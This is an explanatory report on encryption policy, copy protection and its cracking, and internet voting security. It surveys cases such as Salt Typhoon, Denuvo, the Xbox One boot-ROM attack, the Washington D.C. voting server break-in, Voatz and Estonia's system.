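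Accidental matches are a separate problem. Preneel and a colleague assumed that the average EU citizen takes 597 selfies a year. They estimated that the system would falsely report 406 million citizens in its first year if one match were enough for a report, and 69,000 if it took ten. A high threshold would therefore protect most people from accidental reports, but not from an attacker who sends many crafted pictures.

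Companies that scan on their own servers can reduce deliberate attacks by keeping the hash function secret. Keeping it secret is much harder when the software runs on users' phones, where attackers can take it apart. When Preneel's group reported attacks on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, Microsoft answered that malicious manipulation was a known limitation of the technology and not a security vulnerability. That answer is defensible for a tool that runs on Microsoft's own servers, but the limitation is still a problem for anyone who wants to run such a tool on a phone that an attacker controls.

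*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which shares many authors with *Keys under doormats*, critiques client-side scanning, and Preneel refers readers to it for the wider case. His own summary includes the fear that governments would extend scanning from child abuse to terrorism and other crimes, and that authoritarian rulers would misuse it. The phone only compares codes, so the same software could search for a political cartoon if somebody added its code to the list. Such misuse is a prediction about governments that Apple's plan never tested, whereas researchers have demonstrated the matching errors. According to Lear, Apple withdrew the system over privacy concerns, though the police may have seen this as a commercial decision.

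### Greek Vodafone and Salt Typhoon

No country has run exceptional access to end-to-end encrypted messages on the scale that *Keys under doormats* considered, so its predictions have not been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from phone networks, where many governments require companies to build in wiretapping equipment. Abelson and colleagues describe how unknown intruders used such equipment at Vodafone Greece to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. They also report that the NSA found security problems in every wiretap-ready telephone switch that manufacturers submitted for testing.

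The second major case came to light in September 2024, nine years after the paper, when the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone and internet companies, a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. Lear writes that they came in through the interfaces for lawful interception and obtained call records, internet addresses and text messages. The highest estimate he cites for the losses is $15 billion in one year. He adds that the interception systems had existed for more than 20 years, so society could spread the cost over that time. That would be about $750 million a year, although the people whose messages the hackers read did not choose to take the risk.

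These cases support the prediction that foreign spies would attack a built-in access point and sometimes get in. They are weaker evidence about encryption, because a phone company already has access to ordinary calls and text messages. An intruder with enough control of its network might have obtained many of them without the wiretap equipment. With end-to-end encryption the company can't read the messages, so exceptional access would create an exposure that does not exist now. It would also involve far more products and developers than the phone network does. The two cases are good evidence against a remote access point that many officials can use. They are weak evidence against Savage's design, because the Greek and American intruders did not have to defeat anything like his requirement to seize each phone.

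### British and European demands in 2026

In 2022 Apple began to offer Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud data with keys stored only on the user's devices. A 2016 law lets the British government issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 the press reported that the government had used this power to demand access to the data of Apple users worldwide. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain.

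The government refused for almost two years to confirm the order. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The judges rejected the argument that confirming the order would harm national security. They observed that anyone "with even a passing interest" already knew about it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*.

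The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. It also reports that the contents of the notice remain unpublished and that Apple still offered the setting outside Britain in late November. Apple brought one challenge, and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought a separate one with two individuals in March 2025.

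Apple's response in Britain avoided the design problem. Without the setting, Apple's servers hold the keys to most iCloud data, so the company can answer a warrant, as it long has for customers who never turned the setting on. Companies can evidently run a service while holding millions of customers' keys, and *Keys under doormats* did not claim otherwise. But British customers can no longer choose to protect that data from someone who breaks into Apple.

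In the European Union, the main dispute has been over scanning. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child abuse images, and its options for encrypted services included scanning on the user's device. According to Preneel, the European Parliament voted against the plan in February 2024, and narrower proposals followed that would make scanning voluntary at first. In June 2026 he still considered the dispute unresolved. The Commission has also promised a "technology roadmap" on encryption for 2026, which will identify and assess ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data.

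## Copy protection for music, films and games

Film studios, record companies and game publishers use digital rights management (DRM) to try to let customers play a work but not copy it freely. A typical DRM system gives the customer an encrypted file and a licence, which might allow the file to play on only three devices. The player, which can be a program or a machine, decrypts the file and enforces the licence.

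Several experts who had opposed key escrow also studied the problems of DRM. Godwin's *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM* credits an informal group on the risks of copy protection that included Abelson, Bellovin, Blaze and Schneier. The attacker in copy protection is the owner of the player, whereas in the escrow debate these experts had wanted to protect the owner of the phone.

### The customer as attacker

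Encryption normally protects a message from an outsider who intercepts it. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow (2004) told the company's researchers that in digital rights management (DRM) "the attacker is also the recipient". A studio that sells an encrypted film also has to supply the key, hidden somewhere in the player, because customers can't watch the film without it. A skilled customer can then extract the key, or copy the film after the player has decrypted it.

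*The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (Schneier, 2000) had made much the same argument. Almost any protection stops an ordinary customer, but none stops a skilled hacker, who controls the computer and can watch the program run and disable its checks. Schneier (2001) compared making digital files uncopyable to making water not wet. He also argued that a copy-protection scheme fails even if it stops 99.9% of hackers, because one of the rest can write a program that breaks it and give that program to everybody. A safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars is still good, because the rest will rarely try to open it.

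Most people don't need the program, because they can download a copy that somebody else has already unlocked. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, builds a general argument on this. It uses "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs that friends lend each other. The argument rests on three assumptions: some users will get a copyable version of any widely sold work, people will copy works that interest them, and fast connections link these people. If all three hold, protection has to work against every buyer.

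Suppose that a million people buy a film and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting an unprotected copy. The expected number of extractions is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. If the buyers act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. For even a 50% chance of no leak, the studio would have to reduce each buyer's chance of success to about 1 in 1.4 million.

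Hackers share their tools, so one hacker's success can improve everyone's chances. Biddle and colleagues called this weakness "break once, break everywhere". Engineers can reduce it by designing players so that breaking one doesn't help with the next, but a single extracted copy can still spread. How far it spreads depends on the network. Biddle and colleagues concluded that even weak DRM would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups.

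### What happened to the early systems

The film industry encrypted DVDs with the Content Scrambling System. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and others released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. According to Doctorow, Johansen wanted to watch French DVDs on his Norwegian player. The code spread across websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. Experts had predicted that hackers would break the system, but the break did little immediate damage to the business. DVD sales kept growing for several years, and Biddle and colleagues observed in 2002 that downloading a film took so much determination that most people preferred to rent one for a few dollars.

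Record companies tried hiding inaudible watermarks in music. A player that found a watermark would refuse to play an unlicensed copy. In September 2000, the record companies' Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) offered $10,000 to anyone who could remove its protections. In *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, Schneier (2001) advised companies not to trust contests of this kind. A team led by Ed Felten of Princeton University defeated the watermarks. The Recording Industry Association of America threatened to sue when Felten tried to present the results at a conference, but later backed down.

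One of the companies whose technology Felten had attacked disputed the wider conclusion. In a letter that Salon (2002) published, it argued that SDMI had misused watermarks by using an authentication tool to prevent copying. The distinction is reasonable, because a mark that identifies the buyer may help a publisher trace a leak even if it can't stop anyone from playing the copy. However, several buyers can sometimes obscure their marks by averaging their copies.

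Biddle and colleagues pointed out that every player in SDMI's plan would need a secret key to detect the watermarks, usually the same key, and that somebody would eventually extract it. Customers would also prefer players without detectors, so the plan could work only if governments made detectors compulsory.

Blu-ray's designers expected hackers to extract keys, so they gave players different sets of keys. If a player's keys leaked, the licensing body could make new discs unreadable to that player. Hackers began extracting keys from software players within a year of the first discs in 2006. When one key spread across the web in 2007, the licensing body revoked it, and hackers soon published another. Revocation couldn't protect discs already in people's homes, but it could force hackers to extract another key before they could copy new discs.

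Music sellers, by contrast, gave up DRM on purchased songs. In a 2007 public letter, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs the year before, while record companies had sold over 20 billion unprotected songs on CDs. Protecting the online copy of a song achieved little when anyone could copy the CD. Apple's DRM also tied customers to Apple's players, which strengthened Apple's position against the record companies. By 2009 all the major record companies were letting Apple sell songs without DRM. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that a shop would probably earn more from unprotected songs, since a protected song is less useful to a customer than a pirated one.

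### Can a program hide its own key?

A software player has to contain its key, so DRM companies scramble the player's code to make the key hard to find. Computer scientists call this obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so it does the same job but reveals as little as possible about how it works. If a perfect obfuscator existed for every program, a hacker could study a player for years without learning its key.

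In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can protect every program so well that someone with the obfuscated code learns nothing more than someone who can only feed the program inputs and read its outputs. Their proof constructs programs that no obfuscator can protect to this standard.

A simplified version of the proof uses two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply, both random:

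- Program C outputs the reply if its input is the password, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on the password. D outputs 1 if that program gives the reply, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has C and D only in locked boxes can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. With a 128-bit password, it would take about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average to make C output anything else. Someone who has the obfuscated code can give C's code to D as input. Obfuscation doesn't change what C does, so D outputs 1, but it would output 0 if given a program that always outputs 0. Having the code therefore lets someone learn something that the locked boxes hide. The full proof combines C and D into one program.

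Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, this proof relies on contrived programs that take other programs as input. It rules out an obfuscator that protects every program perfectly, but it leaves open whether somebody could hide a key in a particular video player.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, such as one that computes 2*x* and one that computes *x* + *x*, nobody should feasibly be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Cryptographers proposed the first candidate in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an obfuscator whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

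This was a major theoretical result, but it doesn't give film studios what they need. The known constructions are far too slow to run a video player. They also guarantee only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behavior, which doesn't ensure in general that a key stays hidden.

Even a perfect obfuscator would not stop customers from copying films. They could record the film as it plays. They could also give a friend copies of the obfuscated player and the encrypted film, without understanding how either works. To prevent this, studios would need some other way to tie the player to one machine.

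Games are harder to copy by recording than music or films, because a recording of a game is not a playable game. Biddle and colleagues judged that tying a program to one machine was more feasible than protecting music or film, since the program has to resist tampering but not hide secrets. But they added that hackers had broken every such system so far.

### Delay as a goal

In the example with a million buyers, suppose the ten expected extractions occur at random times over a year. The average wait for the first is 365 ÷ 10 = 36.5 days, or about five weeks. If the publisher makes extraction ten times harder, the average wait becomes a year. Neither scheme would stop copying for good, but five weeks of protection is valuable if most customers buy a game soon after its release.

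Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, works by using up a hacker's time. Antipov explains in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* that it rarely depends on a single secret. A hacker who understands one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks and false trails. To crack a game, the hacker has to find every check that matters and remove or satisfy it.

The economist William Volckmann estimated how much this delay is worth. He studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) gives his main results:

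| When hackers crack the game | Estimated loss of revenue | Loss on a game that would have earned $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | 20% | $2 million |
| Six weeks after release | 5% | $500,000 |
| Twelve weeks after release | Near zero | Near zero |

By these figures, copy protection that lasts six weeks instead of being cracked in the first week would be worth about $1.5 million to that publisher. This is evidence against Doctorow's 2004 claim that DRM can't usefully act as a speed bump because anybody can search for a copy that a cleverer person has unlocked. He is right once that copy exists, but the publisher can earn a lot of money before then.

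The exact percentages are uncertain. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that Volckmann had no access to publishers' accounts and estimated sales from user reviews and player counts. It gives the average loss as 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. Hackers may also choose their targets for reasons that affect sales.

The estimates also leave out the drawbacks of DRM. Publishers pay for Denuvo, and some players blame it for slowing their games. RSM's *Studie* describes research suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses. Square Enix often removes it about six months after release, according to InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

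### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Game consoles have delayed hackers for much longer. The manufacturer designs both the hardware and the software and normally doesn't let the owner run other programs. Schneier predicted in 2001 that protection inside such machines would be much harder to break, though not impossible. He also wrote that secure hardware might slow professional pirates by "a few years".

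The protection on Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, lasted more than twelve years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that at a conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated the first successful attack on the console's boot ROM, the code that its processor runs first. The attack briefly disturbs the processor's voltage at two precise moments. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the first disturbance makes the processor skip the step that sets up memory protection. The second interferes with a copying operation, so that the processor jumps to data the attacker controls. Because the boot ROM is fixed in the chip, Microsoft can't repair it with a software update.

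Schneier called the attack "an impressive feat". It confirms that even very good hardware protection eventually fails, but by then Microsoft had replaced the console with a newer model. The protection had therefore lasted through the period when the company sells most of a console's games. It probably lasted that long partly because Microsoft sold many of the same games for PCs, where pirates had easier targets, and gave hobbyists an official way to run their own programs on the console.

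### Law and convenience

Publishers have also relied on the law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 generally forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work or distributing tools for breaking one. Schneier expected this to fail because an American law doesn't bind programmers elsewhere. Norway did prosecute Johansen over DeCSS, but its courts acquitted him.

The law has been more useful against companies than against hackers. The code for breaking DVD encryption has been public since 1999, but a firm that openly sells a DVD copier in the United States still risks a lawsuit. Film companies can also still use the broken encryption to control which players companies sell, by requiring makers of licensed players to follow rules that copyright law does not contain. Doctorow gives the example of region codes, which stop an American player from showing a disc bought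 in France.

The law used to enforce copy protection also harmed researchers. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about weaknesses in protected e-books. Schneier complained that the law protected the entertainment industry while restricting free speech. The law also discouraged the public testing that shows whether a security system works.

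Many of the experts who rejected copy protection recommended better service instead. In *Copy protection technology is doomed*, Wallach (2001) argued that only a reasonably priced service that was "irresistibly better" than free file sharing would stop teenagers from sharing songs, and he saw promise in flat-rate subscriptions. Doctorow told of a mother who tried to copy a *Toy Story* DVD onto tape so that her children wouldn't ruin the disc, but the DVD player's copy protection spoiled the tape. He expected her to eventually learn to download films for free, in which case DRM would have driven away an honest customer.

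Streaming services now offer roughly what Wallach recommended, but most of them still use DRM. Pirated copies of popular series often appear online soon after release, so the continued use of DRM doesn't show that the technical verdict was wrong. Most songs on the big music streaming services can also be bought without DRM, and pirated copies are easy to find, yet many millions of people pay for a subscription. They must be paying mainly for convenience. DRM in streaming has the more modest purpose of stopping ordinary subscribers from downloading the whole catalogue and then cancelling.

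### Cracks and jailbreaks in 2026

It has become harder to delay the cracking of PC games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a general way to bypass Denuvo that hackers developed in late 2025. The user installs a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can intercept Denuvo's checks and supply the answers they expect, so hackers no longer have to remove every check from every game. As Schneier explained in 2000, the owner of a computer can always run something with more control over the machine than the protected program has.

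To use the bypass, people must turn off some of Windows' security features and trust a hacker's code with full control of their computers. Many prefer ordinary cracks, which have also been arriving faster. InternetUA reports that a hacker known as voices38 took about a month to crack *Pragmata*, and that the protection on a new *Lego Batman* game was cracked almost as soon as the game went on sale. By Volckmann's estimates, a crack after one month would cost a publisher between 5% and 20% of its revenue. But his data end in 2022, and nobody has yet published similar figures for games released in 2026.

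In September 2026 Denuvo sued the hacker voices38, whose real name it didn't know, under the DMCA over at least 26 games. The lawsuit apparently frightened a group that had released dozens of bypasses. The group shut down after a member cited legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). But voices38 replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal", and had already released cracks for more games.

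Newer consoles have not held out as long as the Xbox One. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a "landmark" jailbreak of Sony's PlayStation 5, then almost six years old, that removed restrictions on what the console would run. Some players used it to play old discs and others to pirate thousands of games. Nintendo's Switch 2 had been on sale for 16 months when *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported that hackers had broken into it with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, although limitations remained.

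AI may shorten these delays further, because they have depended partly on how few people had the skill and patience to take a system apart. Barr still expects that most players won't bother to jailbreak a console. He cites a 2011 remark by Gabe Newell, whose company Valve runs Steam, that piracy results from bad service by game companies.

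## Internet voting in the United States

In December 2001 Congress told the Department of Defense to test electronic voting for members of the armed forces who were away from home. The department extended the project to civilians living abroad, many of whom faced the same obstacles to voting. The consulting company Accenture built the $22 million system, called the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE). Officials planned to use it to count up to 100,000 real votes from 50 counties in seven states in 2004.

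A voter needed only a Windows computer and an ordinary browser. The browser sent the ballot over an encrypted connection to a central server, which decrypted it, removed the voter's name and encrypted it again for the voter's local election office.

The Department of Defense asked ten outside experts with a range of views to review the security of its internet voting system, according to its later report on the project, *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*. In January 2004, four of them published *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) and recommended shutting the project down immediately. They praised the engineers and doubted that another team could do better, because the department had taken on "an essentially impossible task". They examined numerous variations on the design and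 found the same weaknesses in all of them. They said their verdict would hold until somebody fundamentally redesigned the internet and home computers or made an unforeseeable breakthrough.

Their main worry was the voter's own computer, where malware could change a vote before the browser encrypted it. In 2001 the Code Red worm had infected 360,000 computers in 14 hours, more than three times the number of voters SERVE expected. Intruders or dishonest staff could also read ballots on the server in the moment between decryption and re-encryption.

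*Analyzing Internet voting security* (2004) explained that an attacker could also set up a fake site between the voter and the server. The fake site would pass voters who made the choice the attacker wanted on to the real server. For everyone else, it would imitate the rest of the session so that they believed they had voted. One person with college-level training in programming could mount many of these attacks from another country, and might affect tens of thousands of votes.

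Ten days after the report's date, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz decided not to use SERVE in the election. The four reviewers wrote that the Pentagon had cited security concerns, but the department itself said that the public criticism could undermine confidence in the system. That would be a reason to cancel whether or not the critics were right.

### A mock election in Washington, D.C.

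SERVE's reviewers could study only a design, but six years later the city of Washington let researchers attack a working system. The city planned to let overseas voters return ballots through a website in November 2010, and it first held a mock election and invited anyone to try to break in.

Voters logged in with a PIN they had received by mail, downloaded the ballot as a PDF, marked it and uploaded it. The server then encrypted the file, and only a computer with no network connection held the key to decrypt it. Officials would print the ballots from that computer for counting.

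Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* how they took over the server within 48 hours. To encrypt a ballot, the server ran a command that included part of the uploaded file's name. The programmers had put the name inside double quotation marks, which do not stop the server from running commands hidden in it. The team uploaded files with commands in their names, and the server ran them.

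The team replaced every ballot with a forgery and altered the software so that it would replace later ones too. The server had kept unencrypted copies of the earlier ballots, and the team used its logs to match them to voters. They also found a 937-page file containing the PINs that real voters were to use in the actual election. To mark the intrusion, they made the final page play the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials shut the site down about 36 hours later, after someone on a mailing list asked what tune it played for successful voters. The city dropped its plan to let voters return ballots online.

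Single quotation marks would have prevented the main attack, so the episode alone shows only that one program was insecure. Wolchok and colleagues argued more broadly that web software has countless places where an equally small mistake would give an attacker control of the whole system, and that developers have to find them all. Better methods could weaken this argument, since it depends on how people write software. They also found a problem that is harder to fix, because the logs and backups that help officials detect and undo a break-in also help an intruder work out how people voted.

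### Why votes are not like bank payments

Supporters of internet voting often ask why people can bank on their phones but not vote on them. Suppose malware sends $500 from a customer's account to a stranger. The next statement lists the payment, the customer complains, and the bank traces the transaction and can often reverse it. If the money is gone, the bank can absorb the loss. Banks lose a lot of money to online fraud, but they can find out roughly how much.

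If malware changes a vote from Smith to Jones, the election office can't send the voter a statement showing the change or reverse it, because keeping the ballot secret means holding no record that connects the voter with the choice. The computer scientist Barbara Simons, one of SERVE's four critics, said in *Is the future of voting electronic?* (Hausmann, 2026) that voting would be more secure if voters and officials could confirm each ballot together. "But you can't do that because of the secret ballot," she added. A company could solve the problem for its large shareholders by publishing how each of them voted, but a public election would have to give up the secret ballot to do the same.

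In September 2018 the National Academies' *Securing the Vote* advised against returning marked ballots over the internet until "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" existed. A National Academies press release also called for paper ballots in all American elections by 2020. Three members of the report's committee, Appel, Gilbert and Rivest, later signed the January 2026 statement, so the two judgments are not fully independent.

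Verified Voting's *Consensus Studies Examining Internet Voting* (2024) collects several similar findings, including a 2020 assessment in which four federal agencies called electronic ballot return "high-risk" even with safeguards. It also includes the 2022 conclusion of a working group at the University of California, Berkeley, that it was not feasible to write standards for secure and private online ballot return, although the group's funder, Tusk Philanthropies, campaigns for every American to be able to vote by phone.

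### Voatz

Two months after the National Academies' report, West Virginia became the first state to let some voters, mainly soldiers and others overseas, cast ballots in a federal election with a phone app. The app's maker, a Boston company called Voatz, said it stored votes on a blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

Voatz published no full description of its system. When a University of Michigan researcher examined the app in 2018, the company reported him to the authorities and the FBI investigated. For *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner therefore reverse-engineered the public Android app in 2020 and wrote their own substitute for the server, so that they never interacted with a real election.

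"The Ballot Is Busted Before the Blockchain," a 2020 security analysis of the voting app Voatz, found that an attacker with full control of a phone could disable the app's malware scanner with four lines of code, then change the vote while the screen showed the original choice. An ordinary laptop could try all 100 million possible combinations of the voter's eight-digit PIN in about two days. The blockchain did little to help, because the app sent each vote to a conventional server first and received no proof that the vote had reached the blockchain unchanged. Whoever controlled the server could alter a vote before recording it.

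Voatz answered that the researchers had "fabricated an imagined version of the Voatz servers", and that this invalidated any claim to have compromised the whole system. The objection has some merit for the server, although Specter and colleagues had assumed that the blockchain worked perfectly. It has little merit for the attacks on the phone, which they ran on Voatz's real app. It does not apply to *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), in which the security company Trail of Bits, with access to over 168,000 lines of Voatz's source code, reported 79 findings.

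### How voters can check an encrypted ballot

SERVE, the Washington website and Voatz all required voters to trust software they could not check. End-to-end verifiable voting is the most serious attempt to remove that need. It lets voters and observers check cryptographically that votes were recorded and counted as cast. A common version works like this:

1. The app encrypts the voter's choice, mixing in a fresh random number, and displays a short code computed from the result. Without the random number, all of Smith's voters would send identical encrypted ballots and anyone could recognise them. Once the app has shown the code, it can't swap the ballot for another.
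2. The voter decides whether to inspect this ballot or cast it. To inspect it, the voter has the app reveal the random number to a second device. That device encrypts "Smith" with the same number and compares the results. If they match, the ballot really did contain a vote for Smith. The voter then discards it and makes a new one.
3. When the voter casts a ballot without inspecting it, the election office adds it, still encrypted, to a public list. The voter can look for its code there.
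4. After the polls close, several trustees shuffle the list to break the link between ballots and voters, and publish mathematical proof that they added, removed and changed nothing. Each trustee holds only part of the decryption key, so they have to decrypt the shuffled ballots together.

Voters discard the inspected ballot because the random number used to encrypt it would serve as a receipt if the ballot were cast. A vote buyer who obtained the number could encrypt "Smith" with it, find the same encrypted ballot on the public list and pay the voter. This method therefore gives voters evidence only about ballots that won't count.

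A small number of inspections can expose widespread cheating. Suppose that infected apps alter one ballot in ten and that voters inspect 50 ballots, chosen at random, across the whole election. The chance that every inspected ballot is honest is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. This assumes that the malware can't guess who will inspect, and that the second device is clean.

A voter who catches the app changing their vote cannot prove it. Suppose that malware tries to change 1,000 votes from Smith to Jones and that 2% of the affected voters check. About 20 people discover the fraud and complain, while the other 980 altered votes are counted. Each of the 20 can show officials an opened ballot that contains a vote for Jones, but nobody else saw what they pressed. A Smith supporter who wanted to discredit the election could choose Jones on purpose and make the same complaint.

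If officials annul the election, any 20 liars could get one annulled, but if they let it stand, Jones keeps the stolen votes. The signatories of the 2026 statement call this the lack of a dispute resolution protocol and argue in Princeton CITP's post that officials could take no appropriate action. That is slightly too strong, since officials could examine the complainants' phones and might find the malware, though they still could not learn how the other 980 people had meant to vote.

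The 2% is an assumption, but the real figure is probably low. Appel, writing for Princeton CITP, cites research showing that when polling-place machines print voters' choices on paper, 93% of voters don't look carefully enough to notice a changed vote. Checking a vote on a second device takes much more effort than reading a sheet of paper.

### The dispute over VoteSecure

Bradley Tusk, who made a fortune from Uber stock, has paid for several internet voting pilots in the United States. StateScoop reports that the pilots sometimes raised turnout modestly. According to Appel, all of them used ordinary internet voting with no means of verification. In 2024 Tusk's philanthropy began funding the company Free & Fair to develop a verifiable alternative, and his Mobile Voting Foundation announced the result, VoteSecure, in November 2025. The foundation claimed in its press release that "secure and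 verifiable mobile voting is within reach".

VoteSecure lets voters check an encrypted ballot on a second device and then cast that same ballot, which is easier to understand than inspecting one ballot and casting another. The signatories objected that this again gives voters a receipt that can prove how they voted. A voter who controls the second device can install software that extracts the random numbers used in the encryption and sends them to a vote buyer, who could automate the whole transaction. The signatories also cited a new attack by Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira that can steal votes. Appel had already noted that the developers' threat model marks both hacked phones and large numbers of voters reporting that the system cheated as "Out of Scope".

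The developers replied that they shared many of the critics' goals but disagreed about "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signatories took this to mean that the criticisms were accurate and that the developers knew of no better way. This reading is harsher than the quoted words support, but the developers did not claim in their reply to have solved either problem.

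Kiniry and Zimmerman, who lead the work at Free & Fair, describe VoteSecure as an engine and say another company must build the car. The rest of the system includes procedures for handling failed checks, which nobody knows how to make. They claim that nobody could change the ballot record without being detected if the surrounding system is correct and voters and auditors carry out the checks. This claim is considerably more modest than the foundation's press release. Kiniry knows the critics' case well, having co-written *What We Don’t Know About the Voatz “Blockchain” Internet Voting System* (2019) with three of the later signatories.

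Tusk gave a bolder defence on National Public Radio in December 2025. He said that jurisdictions differ on how to handle disputes and that vendors could build whatever each one wanted. He accepted that malware is a risk but said that polling places and postal ballots also go wrong, for example when trucks lose crates of ballots. Appel answered that jurisdictions had no known method of handling disputes to choose from. He added that officials can usually measure and recover from a local mishap, whereas one distant attacker could invisibly change a huge number of votes. Tusk is right that nobody should demand perfection of phones alone, but an altered electronic ballot, unlike a lost crate, may leave no gap for officials to notice.

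No public election has used VoteSecure. The New York Times reported that Anchorage, Alaska, would soon use it, but the city clerk disavowed the story. Anchorage later sent a cease-and-desist letter to stop Tusk from repeating the claim, according to Free Speech For People, a group that campaigns against internet voting.

### Who votes online now

Experts' objections helped to stop SERVE and the Washington website, but internet voting continues elsewhere. Wolchok and colleagues counted 19 states with some form of it in 2010. Hausmann reports that 32 states allowed some voters to return ballots electronically by November 2026, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same methods. States mostly reserve electronic return for people in the armed forces, citizens abroad and, in some places, voters with disabilities.

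These voters have a serious case for internet voting. Many states let people with disabilities mark a ballot on their own computer, where they can use a screen reader or other aids, but then require them to return it on paper. Some can't do that without help, and may have to give up the secrecy that the experts want to protect. Alexia Kemerling of the American Association of People with Disabilities told Hausmann that shutting people out is "not a secure democracy either". Soldiers may move between registering and voting, and SERVE would have let them do both from any connected computer.

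Few of the experts dispute that some voters need better ways to vote. Jefferson and colleagues wanted better support for military voters and suggested supervised kiosks that would not rely on the internet or on voters' own untrusted computers. But a kiosk is little use to someone who can't travel to it. In 2022 the standards agency NIST studied voting by people with disabilities and still did not recommend returning ballots electronically.

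Advocates for disabled voters want internet voting only for small groups. That weakens the argument about scale, because an attacker who controls a few hundred ballots can rarely change the outcome of more than a close local race. But an attacker could do more damage as more groups become eligible, especially if many states buy from the same vendor.

Emergencies can expand who is eligible to vote online. In November 2026, floods cut off parts of San Juan County, Utah, and Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson issued an emergency declaration that let affected residents vote online, according to Utah Public Radio's *Nearly 250 San Juan County voters used emergency electronic ballots* (2026). They received emails explaining how to reach a portal that Utah already ran for overseas and disabled voters, and 244 people used it. Henderson's office said it was not aware of any security problems.

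Jefferson and colleagues warned in 2004 that people would treat a seemingly successful trial as proof of security and then expand the system. Utah's experience can't show whether its portal is secure. But some of those 244 people might not have voted otherwise, because washed-out roads had blocked the way to polling places.

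## Countries that adopted internet voting

Estonia has offered internet voting to its whole electorate since 2005, whereas American states mostly reserve it for small groups. In the 2023 parliamentary election, 312,181 Estonians voted online, 51.2% of those who voted, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). For the local elections of October 2025, the official election website, Valimised.ee, lists 270,818 online votes out of 594,117, or about 46%.

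### How Estonians vote online

Nearly every Estonian adult has a national identity card with a chip that can prove who its holder is and sign documents. These signatures have the same legal force as ink ones. Voting works like this:

1. The voter downloads the voting application onto a computer, puts the card in a reader and enters a PIN.
2. The voter picks a candidate. The application encrypts the choice, mixing in a random number, and the card signs the encrypted vote after the voter enters a second PIN.
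3. The server stores the signed vote. When voting ends, officials discard any vote that the voter has since replaced, strip off the signatures and shuffle the rest before decrypting them.

Postal voting works similarly when it uses a signed outer envelope and an anonymous inner one. In both systems, secrecy depends on officials separating the two envelopes before they open the inner one.

To protect people from coercion, Estonia lets them vote online as often as they like during the voting period and counts only the last vote. A paper vote at a polling station cancels any online votes. A man who watches his wife vote, or someone who buys her vote, can't be sure that she won't change it later. This protects her only if she has time alone with her ID card, or can reach a polling station, before voting closes.

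Since 2013, Estonian voters have also been able to check their votes with a phone. The voting application displays a QR code containing the random number used to encrypt the vote. The phone scans it, fetches the encrypted vote from the server, and encrypts each candidate's name with the same number until one matches. This checks the vote that will count, unlike the method in which voters inspect a ballot and then discard it. It also gives voters evidence they could show to a vote buyer, so Estonia relies on revoting to make that evidence worthless. InternetUA reports that voters can check only within 15 minutes of voting, and at most three times.

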